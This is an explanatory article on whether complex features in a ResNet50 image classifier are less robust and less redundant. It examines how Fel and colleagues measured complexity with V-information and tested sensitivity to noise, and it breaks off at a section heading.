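# Are complex features in vision networks less robust and less redundant, and what would that mean for feature-based explanations?

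## Features, dictionaries and the claim about complexity

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "chain saw". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers through many simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights, the numbers used in those steps. No programmer writes the rules a network uses to tell a beagle from a basset hound, so interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards. They often describe the network's inner workings in terms of features, which are properties of an image, such as blue sky, a curved edge or a drooping ear, that the network detects while computing its answer.

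Some features take more computation than others. A network can detect blue sky almost directly from the pixels, but it needs many steps to recognise an insect's leg. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured this difference for 10,000 features of one network in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They reported that the features needing more computation were also less robust, meaning their values varied more under image noise, and less redundant, meaning the network stored them with less duplication. Both findings matter to anyone who explains a classifier's decision by listing the features behind it, since a feature whose value changes easily is an unreliable part of that explanation.

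### From pixels to class scores

The study uses a ResNet50, a fifty-layer version of a design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks easier to train. They tested versions of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The design's distinguishing part is the residual connection, which adds each block of layers' input to its output, so that whatever an early block has computed can pass forward unchanged.

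A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the grid, and each filter produces a map of how well every patch of the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) describes maps that shrink from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7 while the number of filters grows. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations.

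This process turns the image into 2,048 maps, or channels, of 49 positions each. The network averages each map into a single number, and the resulting 2,048 numbers form the penultimate layer, whose units this account calls neurons. For each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, on which this network too was trained, the last layer multiplies the 2,048 numbers by 2,048 weights and adds up the products. The sum is the class score, or logit, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. The computation up to the penultimate layer involves many nonlinear operations, but the final step is a weighted sum, which makes the penultimate layer a convenient place to analyze a decision.

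### Why directions and not single neurons

Some neurons in a vision network respond to one kind of thing, such as dog snouts or the colour red, but many do not, which makes it hard to take the network apart neuron by neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether the three shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not, because images optimised to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In the same network, Olah and colleagues also found a fairly clean car detector, which responded to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car signal was spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs.

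A direction is a more flexible unit than a neuron. The 2,048 activations for one image are the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is the special case where the combination contains only that neuron. On this view, a feature (many papers say "concept") is a direction together with a number for each image, called its value, that measures how strongly the direction is present. If features 1 and 2 have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and values $z_1$ and $z_2$, the layer's activations are roughly $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, plus the terms for every other feature in the image.

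If features are directions, a network could also hold far more features than it has neurons, provided it tolerated some interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store features this way. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together,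 so the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that a layer has superposition. A layer can have no more features than neurons, all at right angles, and still contain neurons that respond to several features, because the features' directions do not line up with the neuron axes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) similarly notes that studying one feature can show that it is spread over many neurons, but showing superposition requires finding more features than neurons. Features also need not be single directions, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)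 points to recent work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry. The ResNet50 study assumes from the outset that features are directions, a working hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it.

### Explanations that list features

Heatmaps, the older kind of explanation for image classifiers, mark the pixels that mattered most to a decision, but the viewer has to guess what the network found there. A feature-based explanation identifies the features the network found and shows how much each contributed to the class score.

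In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "beagle", with a class score of 14.0, and the explanation reads as follows.

| Feature | Value in this photograph | Weight for "beagle" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ear | 1.7 | 3.0 | +5.1 |
| Brown, black and white coat | 1.9 | 2.0 | +3.8 |
| Square muzzle | 1.3 | 2.0 | +2.6 |
| Mown grass | 3.8 | 0.5 | +1.9 |
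| Collar | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| Cat's whiskers | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

Each contribution is the feature's value multiplied by its weight for the class, and the contributions add up to the score. The ear and the coat contribute most of the score, but the lawn also adds 1.9 points, which could be a problem if the classifier has to recognize beagles indoors. Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution over many images, ignoring the sign. The names in the left-hand column are the least objective part of the table, because a person chooses them after looking at the images, or crops of images, in which the feature is strongest.

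Real explanations of this kind look much the same. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) broke down a ResNet's "chain saw" category into features that seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 had labelled "shovel", the two most influential features were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. A heatmap of the same picture had not explained the mistake.

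### How the features came out of ResNet50

The 2024 study used an adaptation of the CRAFT method to find the directions. Every later measurement of robustness and redundancy depends on the features this method produced.

Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. It reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, in line with other published ResNet50s. They then ran all 1.2 million training images through it and recorded the final 2,048 channels before averaging. They treated each of the 49 positions in the 7-by-7 grid as a separate sample, which gave them about 58 million samples, each with 2,048 values.

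The next step was to find a dictionary, a set of directions from which all these samples could be rebuilt. Write the samples as the rows of a matrix $A$, the dictionary's directions as the rows of a matrix $D$, and the values that say how much of each direction goes into each sample as a matrix $Z$. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for

$$(Z, D) = \arg\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F ,$$

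where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared errors. The product $ZD$ should come as close to the recorded activations as possible, on the condition that neither matrix contains a negative number. This condition suits the layer, because ReLU has already removed negative activations. It also means that features can only add to one another. Without it, a sample could be rebuilt as a large amount of one feature minus a large amount of another, which is hard for a person to interpret. In practice the condition pushes many values to zero, so that each sample uses a limited selection of features.

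Fel and colleagues set the size of the dictionary at ten features per class, or 10,000 in all. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the layer has neurons, in this case nearly five times as many. When they replaced the network's real activations with ones rebuilt from the dictionary, more than 99% of its predictions stayed the same. This is a good sign that the dictionary keeps the information the last layer uses. It cannot show that ResNet50 has 10,000 features, because the researchers chose that number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Fel and colleagues list other methods, including sparse autoencoders, that might have produced features with different properties.

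For a new image $x$ the dictionary stays fixed, and only the values have to be found. If $f(x)$ stands for the penultimate activations, the values solve a non-negative least-squares problem:

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0} \lVert f(x) - zD \rVert .$$

The problem is convex, so a solver will not get stuck on a poor answer. But there may be more than one best answer, because 10,000 unknowns are being fitted to only 2,048 numbers. All 10,000 feature values are fitted jointly to the same activations, so a change in one can shift others, and no feature's value can be read directly from particular neurons.

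### The two claims

Fel and colleagues mainly studied where and when features arise, rather than robustness or redundancy. To do this, they gave each feature a complexity score, which is high when the feature can be read off only late in the network. Simple features, such as sky, grass and watermarks, formed early and then passed through the residual connections with little change. Complex features, such as whiskers and insect legs, built up block by block and tended to appear later in training.

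The study also examines simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler features when several would do. For example, a network with this bias that could recognise huskies by either the surrounding snow or the shape of their heads would rely on the snow. The ResNet50 showed no such preference after the first epoch, but by the ninetieth its more complex features generally contributed less to the class scores. Fel and colleagues also cite earlier findings that convolutional networks (networks built from sliding filters, as ResNet50 is) favour texture over shape, a stock example of the bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, arguing that the best-known experiment forced a choice between conflicting cues.

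The two claims about complex features come from the same 10,000 features and the same complexity score:

- Complex features are less robust. The higher a feature's complexity score, the more its value tends to vary when the researchers add random noise to the image.
- Complex features are less redundant. The higher the score, the smaller the share of the feature's similarity to the layer's activations that tends to survive when the researchers mask some of the neurons.

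Both claims are about trends across features, and many individual features may not follow them. Neither is a claim that complexity *causes* fragility or a lack of duplication. The evidence is in two short appendices, each with one figure. The paper's abstract mentions neither claim, and its main text mentions each only in passing.

The scope is also narrow. Fel and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS in December 2024, when the ResNet design was nine years old. They repeated one result, on the route that features take through the network, with a second set of weights and a new dictionary, but that network was also a ResNet50, and they did not repeat the noise or masking tests. Vision transformers, a later family of image networks, also have residual connections. Fel and colleagues cite some work suggesting that the two families learn similar features and other work reporting marked differences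 between their layers, and they leave the question to further experiments. Until someone runs those experiments, the two claims describe one convolutional network trained on one collection of photographs, not current models.

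## How complexity is measured by depth of computation

The complexity score behind both claims measures how much of the network has to run before a feature becomes easy to read. Such measures usually start from Shannon's information theory, in which mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information cannot supply this score because it ignores the computation needed to get from the first to the second.

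Fel and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the problem. If someone encrypted every photograph in ImageNet with AES, a standard cipher, anyone with the key could recover the originals exactly. The encrypted files would therefore have the same mutual information with any feature as the originals, but training a classifier on them without the key would be close to hopeless. Scrambling the pixels into a fixed new order also preserves the information but makes it harder to extract.

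The same thing happens inside a network. ResNet50 computes each feature's value from the image by fixed rules, so the pixels completely determine that value, whether the feature is insect legs or blue sky. By the data processing inequality, later layers can keep or lose information about the image but cannot add any. Shannon's measure therefore doesn't capture what fifty layers of computation achieve. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger.

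### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed V-information, which does depend on the work needed to extract information. It counts only the information that a chosen class of predictors can extract. This class is called the predictive family, $\mathcal{V}$, and could contain every possible function, only neural networks of a certain size, or only linear formulas. Each predictor $\eta$ in the family takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of the target $z$. It can also make a prediction without an input, and $\varnothing$ stands for the missing input in the formulas below.

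The definition compares the best prediction without the input to the best prediction with it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) = \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \eta(\varnothing; z)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x) = \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \eta(x; z)\right],$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x).$$

The term $-\log \eta$ is a penalty that is large when the predictor gave a low probability to the value that occurred. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing $x$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$ is the smallest after seeing $x$. V-information is how much seeing $x$ lowers this smallest average penalty. It cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore their input.

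If the family of predictors contains every function, V-information reduces to Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create V-information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its Shannon information but raises its V-information from near zero for any reader who could not have broken the cipher. Xu and colleagues see the same process in deep networks, whose layers compute features that let very simple predictors do well. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as relative to the observer, so a statement about how much information an image contains is incomplete unless it specifies the family of predictors.

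### The formula for linear probes

Fel and colleagues chose linear probes as the family. A linear probe predicts a feature's value as a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with weights fitted over many images. Because the definition calls for a probability distribution, the probe's prediction $\hat{z}$ becomes the centre of a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose variance $\sigma^2$ they fix at one half. The penalty is then

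$$-\log \eta(x; z) = \frac{(z - \hat{z})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant} = (z - \hat{z})^2 + \text{constant},$$

since $2\sigma^2 = 1$. Apart from the constant, the penalty is the squared error.

Without any activations to go on, the best single prediction is the feature's mean, and the average squared error around the mean is the variance, $\mathrm{Var}(z)$. With the activations $f_\ell(x)$ of layer $\ell$, the best probe leaves a smaller average squared error, $\mathrm{MSE}_\ell$. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which gives

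$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(f_\ell(x) \to z) = \mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{MSE}_\ell = \mathrm{Var}(z)\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_\ell}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}\right) = \mathrm{Var}(z)\, R^2_\ell .$$

$R^2_\ell$ is the share of the feature's variance that the probe explains. It is 0 if the probe does no better than predicting the mean and 1 if it predicts every value exactly. Xu and colleagues had already proved this result as a special case of their theory, and it means that the measurement requires only an ordinary linear regression for each feature at each layer.

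If each predictor could fit its own variance instead of using a fixed one, the V-information would be $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - R^2_\ell)$. This expression doesn't depend on $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ and grows without limit as a probe approaches perfection. The regressions would be the same, but layers with near-perfect probes would count for far more.

### From many layers to one score

The complexity score $K$ is one minus the average V-information across the network's $n$ layers:

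$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(z)\, R^2_\ell .$$

A feature that probes can read from the first layers onwards has a high average and so a low $K$. The table gives three invented features, each with a variance of 1, in a four-layer network.

| Feature | $R^2$, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
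| Insect leg | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Faint pattern | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The insect leg and the faint pattern have the same score, $K$, for different reasons. The leg appears late, but a linear probe can recover it perfectly by the last layer. The probe can recover the pattern partly in early layers, but never fully. The second case can arise in ResNet50 because the solver that finds the feature values does not allow negative numbers. This constraint makes a feature's value a nonlinear function of the penultimate activations, so a linear probe may miss some of it even at the last layer. $K$ therefore depends on both how late a feature appears and how well a linear probe can ever recover it.

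A higher score means a more complex feature. The formula implies this, and Appendix C of the original paper confirms it, with 1 for a complex feature that is not available and 0 for a simple one that is fully available. The paper's results all follow the same direction. However, the sentence just after the formula in the main text mistakenly states that a higher score means a readily accessible feature, and the version in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same error.

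These end points are not strict limits. V-information can be as large as $\mathrm{Var}(z)$, so a feature with a variance well above 1 could have a negative $K$. Fel and colleagues argue that the scaling of the data usually keeps the variance near 1, and they found that scores fell between 0 and 1.

Early layers are also hard to probe because they output hundreds of thousands of numbers for each image, and an unconstrained probe with more inputs than training images can fit almost anything, including random values. When Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50 for image classes, they first averaged each channel over all its positions. Averaging preserves how much blue an image contains but not where the blue is. It could therefore make features that depend on the arrangement of parts look less readable in early layers, and so more complex, than they are.

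### What counts as simple and complex

Fel and colleagues computed $K$ for all 10,000 features on 20,000 of ImageNet's validation images. Because there were too many features to inspect individually, they grouped those with similar directions into 150 clusters, averaged $K$ within each cluster and chose 30 clusters that covered the whole range.

The simplest clusters responded to colour and elementary patterns. They included sky, grass, sea, lines, out-of-focus backgrounds and watermarks (the faint lettering printed over stock photographs). The middle range included trademarks, low-quality images and many features related to people, although ImageNet has no "human" category. The complex clusters responded to ears, curves and other structured shapes, and the most complex of all responded to whiskers and insect legs. Both are thin filaments, and Fel and colleagues note that current networks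 are known to have trouble with such shapes, including in path-tracing tasks.

Features related to animals tended to score high. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could be because classifying ImageNet images requires fine distinctions between similar animals. Grass, waves and trees, by contrast, don't belong to any particular class.

They call this part of the study qualitative and exploratory, and the cluster names deserve some caution. An average over dozens of features can hide a wide spread, and a label like "curves" is a researcher's summary of the images that a cluster responds to most. A network might well detect a plain curved edge early on, so something more than that probably put the "curves" cluster near the complex end.

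### When features appear in training

To measure how closely a feature's complexity goes with its late arrival in training, Fel and colleagues turned the same method from layers to time. They took the features of the finished network and trained linear probes to predict their values from the penultimate layer as it had been at each earlier epoch. If $f_n^{(i)}$ is that layer at epoch $i$ and there are $e$ epochs, the timing score is

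$$\Lambda(x, z) = 1 - \frac{1}{e} \sum_{i=1}^{e} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_n^{(i)}(x) \to z\big).$$

A high $\Lambda$ means that a feature became readable late in training. The measure doesn't require the feature to keep the same direction throughout, because each epoch has its own probe.

Across the 10,000 features, the correlation between $K$ and $\Lambda$ was close to 0.5, which leaves about three quarters of the variance in timing unexplained. Some of the agreement also follows from how the two measures are defined. Both averages include the penultimate layer of the fully trained network, so a feature that a linear formula never fully recovers scores higher on each, and both multiply by the feature's variance.

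In a separate analysis, Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch and found that their average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off. Among the most important 1% of features, however, complexity fell as training went on. They compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling towards the early layers.

The comparison suggests that individual features move down through the network, but the analysis did not track them. Each epoch had its own dictionary, so the top 1% at epoch 20 and at epoch 90 are different sets of features, and simple ones may have replaced complex ones at the top. Fel and colleagues also raise the possibility that frequency plays a part, since features that occur often contribute more on average. They tested only one training schedule, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that started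 at 0.7 and fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80, and they call for further work on how such settings affect the result.

### The assumption behind the score

$K$ is supposed to measure how much computation a feature requires. What the probes measure is how readable the feature happens to be at each layer of one trained network. The two agree only if every layer presents the feature in the best possible form for a linear probe, and Fel and colleagues state this as an assumption:

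$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(f_\ell(x) \to z) = I_{\mathcal{V}_\ell}(x \to z),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ is the family of predictors that consist of $\ell$ layers of computation followed by a linear probe. The right-hand side is the best that a network of that depth could do.

A small example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose layer 5 of a network contains two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the feature of interest is their product, $z = ab$. Knowing $a$ alone is no help in guessing the product, and neither is knowing $b$. No weighted sum of the two does any better, so the probe at layer 5 has an $R^2$ of 0. But a single further layer can compute the product exactly, as

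$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a - b) - 1,$$

and at layer 6 the $R^2$ is 1. The score treats layer 5 as if it had made no progress towards the feature, when it has done everything except the last step. If a different network could have produced the product by layer 5, the feature is simpler than its score suggests.

As long as the probes do not overfit, they underestimate V-information, because a layer can fall short of the best possible presentation of a feature but cannot exceed it. $K$ therefore overstates complexity. The overstatement probably differs between features, which could change their ranking. There is little room for error with a colour that is readable from the first layer, but a feature assembled from several intermediate signals could remain one step short of readable for many layers. This makes the scores least certain for the most complex features, and both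 claims depend on those scores.

Fel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a classifier's job is to turn images into a form that a linear formula can separate. Some evidence supports this. When Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict ImageNet's classes from each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with only one slight rise. But Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes only the last layer toward linear separability, and that any separability in the middle layers is a by-product. The falling error rate therefore doesn't show that each layer is as readable as it could be.

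Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, explicitly trained each layer to be linearly readable. They built networks one layer at a time, training each new layer so that a linear classifier placed directly on top of it could predict the image's class, and then freezing it. These networks matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for image recognition in 2012. Results improved when they allowed one or two extra layers between the layer being trained and the classifier, and they could then train a VGG-11, a stronger design, to the accuracy it reaches with ordinary training. It seems that a good intermediate layer sometimes does only part of the computation needed for linear readability, and the next layer completes it. These experiments cast doubt on the assumption, but they concern class labels rather than individual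 features and don't show how far ResNet50 departs from it.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is clearly violated early in training, because some complex features could have a simpler representation than their initial one. The fall in complexity among important features also suggests this. If a network can later make such features readable at an earlier layer, a computation of that depth was always possible, and the scores from the first epochs were too high. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports a related pattern in other networks, where it took a few epochs for the hidden layers to mostly become easier to separate linearly than the raw data.

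The claims about robustness and redundancy use features from the end of training, where the violation should be milder. The violation is a bigger problem for the sedimentation result, because a falling $K$ could mean either that the network has found a shorter computation or that its layers now represent the old one more linearly.

Fel and colleagues give a further condition in their appendix on limitations: each added layer must strictly increase what the network can express. If a feature is harder to read from one layer than from the layer before it, the score again comes out too high. For example, $R^2$ values of 0.80, 0.50, 0.90 and 1.00 give a $K$ of 0.20. If the second layer were given the first layer's value of 0.80, $K$ would be about 0.13.

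Depth can be measured independently of a network's own layers. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of nonlinear layers that can compute it. To estimate this, they trained separate networks, with between 4 and 97 nonlinear layers, to imitate the output of one layer in a target network. The part of the output that a 7-layer imitator reproduces but a 4-layer one does not is a component that needs between 5 and 7 layers. As a check, they trained target networks to copy random networks of increasing depth, and copying deeper networks produced more of the complex components.

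This method avoids the linear-readability assumption, but an imitator may fail because training did not find the right weights, even though they exist. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator as deep as the target cannot in practice learn everything the target computes, so they treat their results as relative rather than as exact layer counts. They also split up a layer's output as a whole and do not score the directions in a dictionary. Training imitators of increasing depth on single features of ResNet50 would test whether a whisker feature needs more layers than a watermark feature. Until then, the main outside support for $K$ is the correlation Fel and colleagues report between it and a measure based on merging neurons.

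### Complexity for a viewer and difficulty of an image

A feature's complexity for the network can differ from its complexity for a person. Whiskers are among the hardest features for ResNet50 to compute, though a person can easily see that they are thin lines. Watermarks are simple for the network, even though a person has to learn to read the lettering in them. This may be because the network only needs to detect that faint lettering is present.

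On average, the two kinds of complexity seem to rise together. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, studied four twelve-layer vision transformers. For every neuron, they took the five images that activated it most and estimated how complex a person would find them, using a model trained on human ratings of 9,600 images. Neurons in early layers mostly responded to images that looked simple, and those in late layers to more complex ones. They also labelled the neurons with an automatic method. Colour labels dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons of one transformer were labelled "green". In the last layer, colour labels were almost absent and most labels named objects, animals or plants. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in a larger transformer, from colours and simple textures through objects to whole scenes.

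These results make it more plausible that depth tracks something general about visual features, and that the ordering in ResNet50 is not peculiar to convolutional networks. But they do not validate $K$. The human ratings apply to whole images, and a cluttered photograph can activate a neuron strongly because of one plain object in it. Both studies also describe the units found at each layer, whereas $K$ is computed by taking features from the end of the network and searching for them in earlier layers. How many separate parts of an image a feature combines is a separate question.

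$K$ is also an average over images, so it cannot show how hard a feature is to read in any one of them. A version of V-information for single cases does this by comparing the two penalties for one image. For the Gaussian probes used here, it is

$$(z - \bar{z})^2 - (z - \hat{z})^2,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the feature's mean. Suppose the mean is 0. In a photograph where the feature's value is 2.0 and the probe predicts 1.5, the result is 4.00 − 0.25, or 3.75, so the activations were a great help. In a photograph where the value is 0.1 and the probe predicts 0.9, the result is 0.01 − 0.64, or −0.63, and simply guessing the mean would have been better. A simple feature can therefore be hard to read in a particular image, as sky might be in thick fog.

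The average of these figures over all the foggy photographs is not a proper measure of the feature's V-information in fog. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cautions against this kind of step because the predictor learned from the whole collection, not just the foggy photographs. A proper score would need probes trained on foggy photographs, and might change the ranking of the features.

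## How much features change when noise is added to an image

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on what happens to the image, because a feature can withstand one kind of change and fail under another. Researchers mostly test four:

- Random noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.
- An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an algorithm has chosen to do as much harm as possible.
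- Natural corruption, such as blur, fog or low light, degrades the whole image in a structured way.
- A shift in the kind of images confronts a network trained on ordinary photographs with, for example, paintings or objects in unusual settings.

Fel and colleagues tested only random noise. Benchmarks of natural corruption usually include random noise among other corruptions, but results for one type of image change often don't carry over to another.

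Random and adversarial changes differ most in how far they move a feature for a given size of change. Suppose a feature's value were a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an image. Random noise would raise some terms of the sum and lower others, mostly cancelling out. An adversarial change of the same overall size would push every term in the same direction and move the feature about 388 times as far as the noise typically would (388 is the square root of 150,528). The features most sensitive to noise would then also be the easiest to attack. Real features are not linear in the pixels, so this may not hold for them.

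In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) added random noise to images that a vision transformer classified correctly until an attack fooled it. With the noise, the transformer classified 98% of them correctly. They also trained transformers that had a narrow layer before the classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Widening that layer raised accuracy on corrupted images from 50.2% to 77.2%, but raised accuracy on attacked images only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

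Training a model on one kind of corruption may not help it with another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer extra training on blurred images. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but its accuracy on noisy images showed little or no change.

The kind of images a network sees can change without any damage to the pixels. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) cites a comparison on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally occurring images that classifiers tend to get wrong, in which vision transformers scored 28.1% and comparable convolutional networks scored 6.5%. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that dictionary features were more robust to such shifts than the original activations.

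Most of these results concern a network's predictions rather than single features, but they are a reason not to extend the ResNet50 finding beyond random noise. Fel and colleagues do extend it a little, writing that it supports theoretical work in which training for robustness may make a network rely on "easy" features. One of the two works they cite is about adversarial robustness, which they did not test.

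### The test on ResNet50

For each of 2,000 validation images $x$, Fel and colleagues made noisy copies

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

in which every pixel value receives its own random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They drew the noise 100 times at each of three levels, $\sigma$ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which comes to 600,000 noisy images. The sensitivity score is the variance of a feature's value over the noisy copies of an image,

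$$\mathrm{Sensitivity}(z) = \mathrm{Var}\big(z(\tilde{x})\big),$$

so a high score means that the feature is less robust.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weakest noise typically changes a pixel by fewer than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is barely visible. The strongest noise changes it by half the full range. The appendix doesn't specify the scale, and many researchers rescale pixel values before feeding them to the network. If the noise was added to rescaled values, it would be only about a quarter as strong.

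The appendix also doesn't explain how the three noise levels were combined into one score. If a feature's response changed in proportion to the noise, its variance would grow with the square of $\sigma$, and the strongest level would account for about 96% of a simple average of the three variances. The result might then mainly reflect how features respond to very heavy noise.

The figure shows that more complex features tend to have higher sensitivity scores. Fel and colleagues report the same tendency when they replace the variance with the range, which is a feature's largest value minus its smallest. The range is a weak check because, like the variance, it measures only spread. For values that follow a bell curve, the range over 100 draws averages about five standard deviations, so it rises and falls with the variance.

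Neither the appendix nor the figure's caption gives a correlation coefficient, so the paper reports the direction of the trend but not its strength.

### What the variance misses

The variance compares a feature's noisy values with one another and never with its value in the clean image. The average squared change from the clean value has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)\big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(z(\tilde{x})\big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[z(\tilde{x})\big] - z(x)\Big)^2 .$$

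The sensitivity score includes only the first part. It omits the second, which is the square of the systematic shift (the distance between the clean value and the average noisy value). Three invented features show how much this omission can matter.

| Feature | Clean value | Average under noise | Standard deviation under noise | Sensitivity score | Typical change from clean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
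| Whiskers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ear | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Sky | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared change. Noise erases the whisker feature in every draw, yet that feature's sensitivity score is zero, the best possible. The ear feature stays near its clean value but has a worse score.

Something like the whisker case could easily happen in ResNet50. Because feature values cannot be negative, a feature that noise pushes to zero in every draw stops varying. Complex features that depend on fine detail, such as whiskers, seem most likely to disappear like this. If so, the sensitivity score understates how fragile complex features are, and the real trend is stronger than the figure shows. But heavy noise could also push a simple feature that depends on a smooth patch of colour to zero, which would make the real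 trend weaker than the figure shows.

The score would reflect some of these losses if Fel and colleagues pooled all 300 draws for an image before taking the variance. For example, a feature that stayed at 1.0 under the two weaker levels and fell to 0 under the strongest would have a variance of about 0.22. If they computed the variance separately for each level, the same feature would score zero.

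Noise causes systematic shifts in networks of this kind. After its first layer, ResNet50 applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) shows that Gaussian noise biases max pooling upwards but does not bias average pooling. Max pooling is biased because the largest of several noisy numbers is usually one that the noise has raised. If nine neighbouring values would all be 1.0 without noise, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their maximum averages about 1.15.

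Later layers could cancel this bias or amplify it. ResNet50 averages over positions just before the penultimate layer, which reduces the variation between noise draws but not a shift that all positions share. A feature could therefore have a small variance and a large shift.

*Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) measured the two effects separately in a network that removes noise from pictures. It averaged each channel over many draws of noise to remove the variation between draws, then compared the averages across noise levels to isolate the shift. In the middle of the network, stronger noise mainly raised the channels' overall level and left their proportions much the same.

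The choice of images also limits what we can learn from the sensitivity score. If the 2,000 images were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, each category had only two, while the dictionary has ten features per category. A feature specific to one kind of beetle would be absent from almost every image. Its score would mostly reflect how often noise activates it in images without that beetle, rather than whether it stays active when noise is added to a photograph of one.

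### Measures that use the clean image
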